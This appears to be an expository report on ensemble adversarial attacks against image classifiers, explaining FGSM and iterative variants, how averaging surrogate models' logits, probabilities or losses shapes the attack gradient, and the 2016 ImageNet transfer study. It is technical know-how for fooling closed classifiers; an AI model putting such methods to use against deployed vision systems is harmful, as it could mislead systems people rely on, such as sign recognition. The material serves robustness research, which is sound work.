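# Ensemble adversarial attacks: averaging the logits of several models to fool an unseen one

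## Adversarial images, surrogate models and the fast gradient sign method

An ensemble adversarial attack tries to fool an image classifier that the attacker cannot inspect. The attacker collects several classifiers that they can inspect, alters an image slightly so that it misleads them, and presents the altered image to the closed one. In the best-known version, the attacker averages the open models' raw class scores (logits) and changes the image to push that average further from the correct answer.

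The method belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way systems learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites altered images that led classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Researchers also use these attacks to look for weaknesses in a model before its release.

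### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a function from pixel values to a label. A colour image holds three numbers per pixel, each between 0 and 255, and "pixel" below means any one of these numbers. A neural network first turns all of them into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the label. A further step, the softmax, turns the logits z into probabilities p that sum to one:

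pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … ), with one term below the line for each class.

Suppose a classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox gives a photograph of a cat the logits 3, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.09, 7.39 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 28.47, gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change them.

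The cross-entropy loss measures how wrong the classifier is on one image. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true class, here −ln 0.705, or 0.349. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

The margin is the logit of the true class minus the largest logit of any other class. In the example it is 3 − 2 = 1. A negative margin means an error, and the images with a margin of zero form the decision boundary. A loss below ln 2 (0.69) gives the true class more than half the probability, so the predicted label must be right. A loss above the logarithm of the number of classes (1.10 for three) gives it less than an equal share, so the predicted label must be wrong. Between these two values the prediction can be right or wrong, so an attack can raise the loss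 considerably without changing the predicted label.

### What counts as an adversarial image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable. Changes about a sixteenth as strong, designed to fool the classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero.

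Most later work instead limits the size of the change and looks for the most damaging image within that limit. The limit is usually a perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon), on each pixel separately. No pixel in the altered image x′ may differ from the same pixel in the original image x by more than ε, so the permitted images fill a box around x with sides of length 2ε. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used bounds of 16 or less in most of its experiments, because people see such a change as slight noise, if they notice it at all. A bound of 16 is still a common choice.

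Kurakin and colleagues call every output of such a procedure an adversarial image, whether or not it fools anything. The success rate is then the share of adversarial images that do what the attacker wanted. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong label the attacker chose in advance. The difference is large on ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of this research, because it has so many similar classes. A non-targeted attack there may succeed just by making the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

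### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and weights and can compute how changing each pixel affects its loss. Nearly every other setting is called "black-box", a term that covers two different situations. In the first, the attacker can send images to the classifier and adapt to its outputs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide these query attacks further by whether the outputs contain scores or only a label. In the second, the attacker sees no outputs before the final attempt. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) specifies that the attacker has no access to the target's weights or gradients and makes no queries while building the image.

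An attacker who gets no answers from the target model has to make the adversarial image on a surrogate model, which is open to inspection, and hope that it also fools the target. An adversarial image transfers when it fools a model that was not used to make it. The surrogate and the target can have different architectures, but they must perform the same task, a condition that *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) includes in its formal definition. In experiments, the "unseen" target is normally a model that the researchers own but leave out of the attack, which lets them count its errors afterwards.

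In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had already shown that adversarial images transfer between models. They built images to fool one small digit network and tried them on others with different layers or different training data, where a sizeable fraction still caused errors. Images built against the larger of two similar networks fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, compared with 6.6% in the other direction. Stronger random noise fooled neither network.

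### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

J(x, y) is the loss on image x with true label y. The gradient ∇ₓ J is a list with one number per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function reduces each number to +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero), so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

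The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, not their sizes, because it limits the change to each pixel separately. For a small change η, the loss rises by about g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + …, where g is the gradient. Each ηᵢ can be anywhere between −ε and ε regardless of the changes to other pixels, so the sum is largest when every ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, even where gᵢ is tiny. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. If the limit were instead on the Euclidean length of the whole change, a larger change to one pixel would leave less room for the others, and the best change would be proportional to the gradient.

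For example, in a simplified version of the cat classifier, the image has three grey pixels with values 100, 150 and 200, and each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

| Class | Weights on the three pixels | Constant | Logit before | Logit after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.03, −0.02, 0.01 | 1 | 3 | 2.04 |
| dog | −0.02, 0.02, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.64 |
| fox | 0, 0.01, −0.02 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

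For such a model, the gradient is the probability-weighted average of the three classes' weights, minus the weights of the true class. For the first pixel that is 0.705 × 0.03 + 0.259 × (−0.02) + 0.035 × 0 − 0.03, or about −0.014. The other two entries are about 0.011 and −0.004. The signs are minus, plus, minus, so with ε = 16 the new image is 84, 166, 184. The margin falls from 1 to −0.60, the loss rises from 0.349 to 1.11, and the label becomes dog. A change proportional to the gradient, scaled to a largest change of 16, would lower the margin only to −0.36, because it changes the third pixel much less.

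The same toy example shows why targeted attacks are harder. Suppose the attacker wants the label to be fox. The fox logit has to gain 3 on the cat logit, but no image within the bound makes it gain more than 1.44. In this case, the targeted formula produces the same step as before, and the resulting label is dog.

With three pixels, the change to each must be fairly coarse. Real images need far smaller changes because the small effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear score can shift by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. This shift grows with n even though the bound ε on each value stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight of only 0.00001, shifting each value by a single level out of 255 moves the score by about 1.5. Random noise does not build up like this, since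 its expected effect on a linear score is zero.

For a two-class linear model (logistic regression), FGSM finds the most damaging image in the box exactly. For a deep network it is an approximation, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it works because such networks behave largely linearly. They similarly argued that adversarial images transfer because models trained on the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that hurts one tends to hurt another. To test this, they compared a deep network with a shallow linear classifier on adversarial digits. When both were wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a deliberately non-linear model.

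Later work has cast doubt on this linearity explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided networks into the regions where they are exactly linear. It found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more region boundaries than a path in a random direction. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes a rival account, in which classifiers rely on patterns that do predict the label but that small changes can disrupt. Models trained on similar photographs could well share such patterns, which would also produce transfer. FGSM can still work if the linearity explanation is wrong, because it needs only the gradient at x to be a useful guide across the box, a much weaker condition than linearity.

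### Many small steps

On a curved loss surface, the slope at the starting point goes stale as the image moves. The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the "basic iterative method", and most later papers call it I-FGSM:

x₀ = x, and xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one level per step, for 20 steps when ε was 16. Others set α to ε divided by the number of steps, so that no pixel can move more than ε from its original value. The extra steps make no difference in the toy classifier because the gradient's signs never change, and sixteen steps of one level again end at 84, 166, 184. In a real network the signs change along the way, and I-FGSM recomputes them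 at each step.

I-FGSM, which takes many small gradient steps, often reaches a success rate near 100% on the model under attack, which FGSM rarely does. On other models, FGSM frequently does better. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, noticed that the methods best at fooling the source model transferred worst. They suggested, without testing it, that many-step images overfit to one network's weights. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, give a similar explanation. They argue that a single step underfits the surrogate, while many greedy steps reach a poor local maximum of its loss that other models do not share.

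Newer tests show the same pattern. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM easily beat FGSM on the surrogate but did worse on all twelve other models, though only slightly worse on a couple of the defended ones. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) reports that attacks with one step transferred better than those with four or more.

FGSM tends to transfer better than I-FGSM, but the size of the gap depends on which images are counted. The 2016 comparison first counted only images that had already fooled the source model, which favors FGSM because it excludes the many FGSM images that fail on that model. Over all images, the gap was much smaller. Dong and colleagues also found a few pairs of models where I-FGSM transferred better. Transfer depends on more than the number of steps. In *Adapting Step-size* (2023), I-FGSM fooled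 unseen models less often as the number of steps increased, while variants that used past gradients stayed roughly level. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) found that larger steps helped several attacks with momentum, which accumulate gradients from step to step.

### Why one surrogate is often too few

Better step rules leave the underlying problem unsolved, because an attacker with a single surrogate cannot tell which of its weaknesses are unique to it. Suppose a second classifier also gives the cat image a margin of 1 over dog, and its cat weights minus its dog weights are 0.05, −0.04 and −0.06. For the first classifier, the same differences are 0.05, −0.04 and 0.01, so the two models have matching signs for the first two pixels and opposite signs for the third. The image 84, 166, 184 darkens the third pixel, which slightly helps the attack on the first model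 but makes it fail on the second, where the margin stays positive at 0.52. Brightening the third pixel instead gives 84, 166, 216, which fools both models, with margins of −0.28 and −1.40, but an attacker who saw only the first model would have had no reason to try it.

Dong and colleagues suggest that an image that fools several models at once may have been changed in a direction that misleads such models generally, which makes it more likely to fool another. How much this helps should depend on how different the models are. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve digit networks that differed only in their random seeds and combined them into one classifier. They allowed each pixel to change by up to a quarter of its range, which is a generous bound. Images built against all twelve networks fooled the combined classifier 91.1% of the time, and images built against just one fooled it 87.9%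 of the time. For models this similar, a single surrogate does almost as well as the full set. Where the models disagree, as they do over the third pixel, the attacker needs a rule for combining their gradients, and averaging the logits is one such rule.

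## Three ways to average models, and what the weights do

To get a single gradient from several surrogates, an attacker can average their logits, their probabilities or their losses. Wang and colleagues credit probability averaging to the first ensemble attack, by Liu and colleagues, and the other two schemes to Dong and colleagues. The schemes differ only in where the averaging happens, and this changes how much each surrogate influences the final image.

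### The three losses

Surrogate k gives class j the logit zₖ(j) and the probability pₖ(j). The true class is y, the ensemble weight of surrogate k is wₖ, and Σₖ means a sum over all surrogates. The attacker tries to raise one of these losses:

Loss averaging: J_loss = Σₖ wₖ · (−ln pₖ(y))

Probability averaging: J_prob = −ln( Σₖ wₖ pₖ(y) )

Logit averaging: J_logit = −ln q(y), where q = softmax( Σₖ wₖ zₖ )

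In logit averaging, q holds the probabilities of the averaged model, which applies the softmax once, to the averaged logits.

Suppose three surrogates, A, B and C, classify a cat photograph as cat or dog, with margins of 4, 1 and −0.5 in favor of cat, so C is already wrong. A margin m corresponds to a true-class probability of 1/(1 + exp(−m)), which gives 0.982, 0.731 and 0.378. With equal weights, averaging the models' losses gives 0.435, averaging their probabilities gives a loss of 0.361, and averaging their logits gives a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.201. This example and the other numerical examples below were worked out for this report and don't come from a published study.

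### What each surrogate adds to the gradient

For a single model, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the sum over classes of each logit's gradient times an error. The error is p(j) for a wrong class j and p(y) − 1 for the true class y. Following the gradient therefore raises the wrong classes' logits in proportion to their probabilities and lowers the true class's logit.

With loss averaging, the ensemble gradient is the weighted sum of these gradients, Σₖ wₖ ∇Jₖ, where Jₖ is surrogate k's own loss. A surrogate that is confidently right has errors close to zero and hardly affects the result.

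Probability averaging brings in a second factor. The derivative of −ln p̄, where p̄ = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(y), is −(1/p̄) Σₖ wₖ ∇pₖ(y). Since Jₖ = −ln pₖ(y), the gradient of pₖ(y) is −pₖ(y) ∇Jₖ. Substituting this gives

∇J_prob = Σₖ [ wₖ pₖ(y) / p̄ ] ∇Jₖ.

The factor in brackets is the surrogate's share of the averaged true-class probability. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015), a study of ensemble training, derives the same factor for equal weights.

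For logit averaging, the single-model formula applies directly to the averaged model. The errors come from q, and the gradient of each averaged logit is Σₖ wₖ ∇zₖ(j). Every surrogate's logit gradients are therefore multiplied by the same errors, q(j) for a wrong class and q(y) − 1 for the true one, however right or wrong that surrogate is. *Why M Heads are Better than One* found that sharing errors this way hurts training, because it removes the differences between the networks' gradients. This doesn't affect an attack, because the surrogates are already trained and the attack doesn't change them.

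With two classes, each ensemble gradient is a sum of the surrogates' margin gradients, each multiplied by a number, the surrogate's push. The push is wₖ(1 − pₖ(y)) for loss averaging, wₖ pₖ(y)(1 − pₖ(y))/p̄ for probability averaging and wₖ(1 − q(y)) for logit averaging. If the three margins are equally steep, the shares are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 4 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Probability of cat | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.378 |
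| Error (1 minus that probability) | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.622 |
| Share of the push, loss averaging | 2% | 30% | 68% |
| Share of the push, probability averaging | 4% | 44% | 52% |
| Share of the push, logit averaging | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Loss averaging puts two thirds of the gradient weight on C, the only surrogate that is already wrong. Probability averaging gives the most weight to surrogates near the decision boundary, because p(1 − p) is largest when p = 1/2.

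These shares can determine whether the attack brightens or darkens a pixel. Suppose brightening a pixel lowers the margins of A and B and raises that of C, all at the same rate. Logit averaging brightens the pixel, because the models have equal weight and brightening lowers two of the three margins. Loss averaging darkens it, because C has 68% of the weight. Probability averaging also darkens it, because C has 52%.

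The imbalance in loss averaging reverses in a targeted attack. With two classes, "anything but cat" and "dog" are the same goal, but a targeted attack lowers the loss for dog instead of raising the loss for cat. A surrogate's error is then its probability of cat, and the shares become 47%, 35% and 18%, with the largest going to the surrogate that is hardest to fool. The other two schemes' shares do not change. This fits the reasoning of one team in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a 2017 contest. The team chose loss averaging so that its targeted attack would concentrate on the classifiers that were harder to perturb.

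With more than two classes, the schemes can also push towards different wrong labels. Suppose the classes are cat, dog, fox and lynx, and one surrogate gives them the logits 3, 2, 0 and 1.5, while another gives them 3, 0, 2 and 1.5. Loss averaging pushes the first surrogate mainly towards dog and the second mainly towards fox. The averaged logits are 3, 1, 1 and 1.5, so logit averaging pushes both mainly towards lynx, which ranks third in each surrogate but has the highest average logit of the wrong classes.

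Equal pushes may not be best. Surrogate A may be so far from its boundary that no permitted image can fool it, so its third of the push would be wasted. Work on C may be wasted too. Logit averaging with fixed weights still keeps every surrogate throughout the attack. Sangxia Huang, another entrant in the 2017 contest, instead chose by trial and error which networks to include at each step, and saw little benefit late in an attack from keeping undefended networks that the image already fooled.

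The choice of loss also matters. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) mainly used a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. For a targeted attack, this loss is the largest logit among the other classes minus the chosen class's logit, and it stops falling once the chosen class leads by a set amount. Averaging these losses gives each surrogate a constant push until the image fools it by that amount, and none afterwards. Loss averaging did best in their experiments, whereas Dong and colleagues, who used cross-entropy, got their best results with logit averaging. These findings need not conflict, because averaging margin losses distributes the push across surrogates very differently from averaging cross-entropy losses.

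Another argument for logit averaging is that it preserves the contribution of very confident models. A surrogate with a margin of 20 has an error of about two in a billion, so it contributes almost nothing under loss or probability averaging. *Strength in Numbers* (2018), which tests a defence that averages probabilities, raises the concern that a saturated softmax could hide useful gradients in this way, so it repeats its attacks using the logit margin directly.

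*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* argues, less convincingly, that logit averaging is better because its gradient is much stronger. The paper's formula computes the shared error from the mean of the surrogates' probabilities, but differentiating the loss shows that it should use the softmax of their mean logits. In the three-surrogate example, this correction reduces the error from 0.303 to 0.182, which makes the total push smaller than under probability averaging (0.215) or loss averaging (0.303). The gradient's overall strength also makes no difference to FGSM, which keeps only the signs.

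### Averaged logits as a geometric mean

A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every class of that model. The constants cancel in the softmax, so averaging logits amounts to averaging the logarithms of probabilities:

q(j) = p₁(j)^w₁ · p₂(j)^w₂ · … / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all classes. The result is a normalised weighted geometric mean. *Coupled Ensembles of Neural Networks* (2017) derives the equal-weight version. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) treats the geometric mean and the ordinary average used in probability averaging as members of the same family, the power means.

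In the example, the geometric means are 0.647 for cat and 0.144 for dog. Dividing 0.647 by their sum, 0.792, gives a cat probability of 0.818, which corresponds to a margin of 1.5. The ordinary average of the cat probabilities is 0.697.

The identity helps explain why Dong and colleagues preferred logits. They argue that logits capture the logarithmic relationships between predictions and so preserve fine detail in each model's output. If two surrogates have margins of 4 and 8, their probabilities are 0.982 and 0.9997, which barely differ in an average of probabilities. In an average of logits, the second surrogate counts as twice as far from an error.

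The logit-averaged loss can never exceed the averaged loss. A single model's loss can be written as

J = ln( Σⱼ exp z(j) ) − z(y).

The first term, log-sum-exp, is a convex function of the logits, so its value at an average of several inputs is at most the average of its values at those inputs. The second term is linear, so averaging the logits first gives the same result as averaging the term's values. Therefore J_logit ≤ J_loss for any non-negative weights that sum to one. *Beyond Interaction Capacity* (2026) proves the two-class case with equal weights.

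The gap between the two losses is −ln Z. In the example, it is 0.435 − 0.201 = 0.234, or −ln 0.792. The gap is zero only when all positively weighted surrogates give the same probabilities, so it measures their disagreement. *Ensembles of Spiking Neural Networks* (2020) similarly notes that the error of a normalised geometric mean is lower than the members' average error whenever their predictions differ.

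*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that probability averaging satisfies the same bound, J_prob ≤ J_loss. Either J_prob or J_logit can be the larger of the two. For two surrogates with margins of 1 and −5, the logit-averaged loss is 2.13 and the probability-averaged loss is 1.00, whereas the logit-averaged loss was the smaller one in the three-surrogate example.

These bounds were proved for people who want accurate ensembles, and therefore a low loss. For a non-targeted attacker, they mean that raising J_logit to some value guarantees an average loss at least as high. A high J_loss doesn't guarantee an equally high J_logit, since part of it may come from disagreement between the surrogates. A targeted attacker wants a low loss, so J_loss is safer to minimise, because lowering it also lowers the upper bound on the other two. The contest team that chose loss averaging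 gave this reason and a practical one, that J_prob is harder to optimise because it couples the classifiers inside a single logarithm.

### Why the weights are non-negative and sum to one

The weights determine which way the attack changes a pixel when the surrogates disagree about it. In the earlier example with two classifiers and three grey pixels, the classifiers disagree only about the third pixel. Brightening it by one level raises the first classifier's margin by 0.01 and lowers the second's by 0.06. With equal weights, brightening each of the three pixels by one level changes the average margin by 0.05, −0.04 and −0.025 respectively, so FGSM produces 84, 166, 216, the image that fools both classifiers. The third pixel changes direction only if the first classifier's weight exceeds 6/7.

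A negative weight would reward the attack for making a surrogate more correct. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the average effect of the third pixel becomes 0.045, so the attack darkens it and no longer fools the second classifier. Negative weights also mean that the averaged model can be wrong when every surrogate is right. For example, with the same weights, surrogate margins of 1 and 4 average to −0.5.

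The requirement that the weights sum to one matters only for logit averaging. In loss averaging, doubling all the weights doubles the loss, which leaves the signs of its gradient unchanged. In probability averaging, doubling the weights subtracts ln 2 from the loss, which leaves the gradient itself unchanged. In logit averaging, doubling the weights doubles every averaged logit, which is the same as halving the softmax temperature. Some systems divide the logits by this number to make the probabilities more or less extreme. The predicted label stays the same, and with two classes so do the signs of the gradient. With more classes, the gradient changes how much weight it gives the other classes relative to each other. For averaged logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for fox, the gradient gives dog 7.4 times as much weight as fox. If the weights sum to two, it gives dog 55 times as much. Fixing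 the sum at one lets the attacker shift influence between surrogates without changing the temperature.

The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution over the surrogates, which is how *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) describes them. The averaged logits are then the expected logits of a surrogate drawn at random from that distribution. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021) observe in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* that experiments with all three schemes usually set every weight to 1/K, where K is the number of surrogates. The winner of the non-targeted track in the 2017 contest instead gave seven of its eight models a weight of 1/7.25 and the eighth, an adversarially trained one, a quarter of that.

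### Logit scale as a hidden weight

Models with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the attack, because their logits can differ in scale. Doubling all of a model's logits does not change its labels, so the same images fool it, but its margin becomes twice as steep. If A's logits double in the three-surrogate example, its contribution to the logit-averaged gradient also doubles, and the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%, as if A had twice the weight of the others.

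Under loss averaging, the same change has the opposite effect. A's margin rises to 8 and its error drops to about 0.0003, so its share falls from 2% to less than 0.1%, even though its margin is twice as steep.

This scaling can also change an attack's result. In the three-pixel example with equal weights, multiplying the first classifier's logits by more than six makes its small effect on the third pixel outweigh the second classifier's larger one. The attack then produces 84, 166, 184, which no longer fools the second classifier.

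*Why M Heads are Better than One* notes that averaging scores assumes the members produce scores of similar relative size. One remedy is to rescale the models' outputs before averaging them. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019) do this in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, where the ensemble is built to resist attacks. They divide each model's outputs by the average of a lower bound on its margins, arguing that a model's robustness depends on the size of its margin relative to its sensitivity to the input.

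It is less clear that rescaling helps in practice. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) compared ways of combining audio and video classifiers in ensembles of two to eight models. Averaging the logits without rescaling was the most accurate method at every size. Averaging probabilities did worse, even after the researchers chose a temperature for each type of model to make its probabilities more reliable. This shows that a mismatch in scale need not ruin an ensemble's predictions. But the paper did not test averaging rescaled logits, and it measured accuracy on ordinary data, so it is weak evidence about attacks.

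Another remedy is to ignore the sizes of the gradients. *TREND* (2020) reports that one model's gradient often dominates the ensemble average, especially in weak attacks, and that the resulting image then fails to fool several models at once. One of its two fixes averages only the signs of the models' gradients. The other changes a pixel only if all the models' gradients have the same sign there. In the three-pixel example, the signs differ at the third pixel, so both methods leave it unchanged. They give pixel values of 84, 166, 200, which fool both classifiers with a margin of −0.44 on each. Multiplying a model's logits by a positive number has no effect on either method, apart from rounding. The drawback is that a large gradient counts no more than a small one.

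### What fooling the average guarantees

An attacker can check whether an image fools the averaged model, but this says surprisingly little about the individual surrogates. Suppose the averaged logits rank some wrong class j above the true class y. Then

Σₖ wₖ ( zₖ(y) − zₖ(j) ) < 0.

The weights are non-negative, so this sum can be negative only if at least one surrogate with a positive weight also ranks j above y. That surrogate is wrong, though its top choice may be a third class. The other surrogates may still be correct. For example, if an attack pushes C's margin from −0.5 to −6 while A's and B's stay at 4 and 1, the mean margin is −0.33, so the averaged model predicts dog even though A and B still predict cat.

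The same argument gives the same minimum for probability averaging, but a single badly fooled surrogate has less effect. The probabilities of cat are now 0.982, 0.731 and 0.002, which average to 0.572, so the probability-averaged model still predicts cat. Once C's probability of cat is near zero, lowering C's margin further barely changes the average, and the attack has to target A and B instead. With logit averaging, lowering C's margin keeps lowering the average, because logits have no lower bound.

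*Are Ensembles Getting Better all the Time?* (2023) points out that with a convex loss, an ensemble always does better than its worst member. For an attacker, this means that at least one surrogate's loss is at least as high as the averaged model's.

An image can also fool every surrogate without fooling the average. Suppose two surrogates give an image of a cat the logits 1, 2, −3 and 1, −3, 2 for cat, dog and fox. The first predicts dog and the second predicts fox, but the averaged logits are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the averaged model correctly predicts cat by a margin of 1.5. This cannot happen with two classes, because the margin of the average then equals the average of the margins. The margin of the average can be larger when there are more classes, since the surrogates may predict different wrong ones. An attacker therefore has to check each surrogate separately to know whether an image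 fools them.

Cai and colleagues observe that images built with arbitrary weights often fool every surrogate model in the ensemble, but that this doesn't guarantee they will fool an unseen model.

### When an unseen target falls

The condition for success is easiest to state with two classes. Let M be the weighted average of the surrogates' margins on the altered image, and let T be the target's margin on the same image. The target is wrong when T is negative, which happens exactly when T − M < −M. So the attack must push the surrogates' average margin further below zero than the target's margin lies above that average.

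In the three-pixel example, the altered image (84, 166, 216) has an average margin of −0.84. Suppose a target also starts with a margin of 1, and that brightening each pixel by one level changes this margin by 0.04, −0.03 and −0.01. Its margin on the altered image is −0.28, which is 0.56 above the average but still negative, so the attack succeeds. A second target differs only in the third pixel, where the effect is 0.02. Its margin is 0.20, which is 1.04 above the average and positive, so the attack fails.

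These distances depend on the scale of the target's logits, which the attacker does not know, so a distance of 0.56 can't be interpreted on its own. The condition holds at any scale because scaling cannot change the sign of T. With more than two classes, the same reasoning applies to the gap between the true class and each other class. The target misclassifies the input if any of these gaps is negative, even if the class it predicts differs from the averaged model's prediction.

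For models whose margins are linear in the pixels, it is possible to say more precisely what the target must have in common with the surrogates. Let S be the sum of the absolute values of the target's margin gradient, and let a be the share of S on pixels where the target's gradient has the same sign as the average gradient. If both gradients are nonzero at every pixel, one step of FGSM lowers the target's margin by

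ε · S · (2a − 1).

The first target agrees with the average on all three pixels, so its margin falls by 16 × 0.08, or 1.28. The second has seven ninths of its gradient on pixels where it agrees, so its margin falls by 0.80. If this share, a, is below one half, the attack makes the target more confident in the right answer.

The average gradient does not have to agree strongly with the target's for the attack to work. Xiong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the signs of different ImageNet models' gradients and found it extremely low. If every pixel matters equally, this similarity equals 2a − 1, where a is the share of pixels on which the signs agree. Suppose the similarity between the average gradient and the target's is 0.05, so they agree on 52.5% of pixels. In a colour image with 150,528 values, each with an effect of 0.00001 on the target's margin, a bound of 16 could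 lower the margin by 24.1 with perfect agreement. With a similarity of 0.05, the margin falls by 5% of that, or 1.2, which is enough to overturn a margin of 1.

Averaging can improve the agreement by cancelling the parts of the gradient that are specific to each surrogate. Suppose each surrogate's gradient is the sum of a part common to all models, including the target, and an independent random part with the same variance for every surrogate. The average keeps the common part unchanged, because the weights sum to one, and multiplies the variance of the random part by the sum of the squared weights. With K surrogates, this sum is smallest when the weights are equal, where it is 1/K. For three surrogates that is 0.333. It rises to 0.375 if the weights are a half, a quarter and a quarter, the proportions that doubling A's logits produced. The contest winner's unequal weights give 0.134, compared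 with 0.125 for eight equal ones, so they increase the variance only slightly.

This calculation assumes that every surrogate resembles the target equally. If one resembles the target more closely than the rest, giving that one extra weight may help more than the added noise hurts. Averaging also cannot remove a quirk that all the surrogates share and the target lacks, because it looks just like part of the common gradient.

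## The first ImageNet study and its test on a commercial classifier

Until 2016, researchers had studied transfer mostly on small images such as handwritten digits, with about ten possible labels. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied it on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. They also proposed the ensemble attack, hypothesizing that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017.

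### Five networks and a hundred photographs

The study used five networks that others had trained: ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which share a design but differ in depth, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Their accuracy on ImageNet's validation photographs ranged from 68.3% to 74.6%. Liu and colleagues drew 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly. For the targeted attacks, they chose a wrong label for each photograph by hand, far in meaning from the true one. Each network served in turn as the target, with the other four as surrogates.

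The study set no bound on the perturbation and instead reported the distortion, which is the root mean square of the changes to the pixel values. If no pixel value changes by more than a bound of 16, the distortion can't exceed 16. The study's main results have average distortions between 17 and 31, so the changes were larger than most later work allows.

The attack on a single surrogate used 100 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser. Adam keeps a running average of each pixel's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The step size therefore depends mainly on a chosen learning rate and hardly at all on the gradient's size. A learning rate of 4 gave distortions of about 23. A much smaller rate gave distortions of 1.2 to 1.6, which fooled the surrogate every time, but the other networks still labelled 84% to 100% of those images correctly.

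### Targeted and non-targeted results

The table gives the results for each held-out network. "Best single" is whichever of the other four networks did best as the only surrogate. The targeted columns show how often the held-out network gave the attacker's chosen label, so higher numbers are better for the attacker. The non-targeted columns show how often it still gave the correct label, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

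| Target | Targeted: best single, distortion about 23 | Targeted: best single, about 31 | Targeted: four surrogates, about 30 | Non-targeted: best single, about 23 | Non-targeted: four surrogates, about 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 5% | 38% | 19% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 2% | 43% | 13% | 1% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 2% | 46% | 17% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 2% | 24% | 19% | 6% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 1% | 11% | 5% | 5% |

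Targeted attacks made with one surrogate almost never transferred, while those made with four transferred 11% to 46% of the time. The ensemble images were also more distorted, which could have explained the difference. Liu and colleagues therefore raised the single-surrogate distortion to about 31, but the best transfer rate was still only 5%.

Similarity between the target and the surrogates matters more. When the target was a ResNet, two of the four surrogates were also ResNets. When it was VGG-16 or GoogLeNet, no surrogate had a closely related architecture, and the attack did much worse. An attacker who faces an unfamiliar design should expect a success rate closer to the 11% and 24% than to the 46%. These percentages are rough because each is based on only 100 photographs. The 95% confidence interval for GoogLeNet's 11% runs from about 6% to 19%.

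The targeted images did not always work on the surrogates either, because an image can fool the ensemble's average without fooling every member. Each surrogate gave the chosen label for 63% to 99% of the images, whereas an image built against a single network at distortion 23 always got the chosen label from that network.

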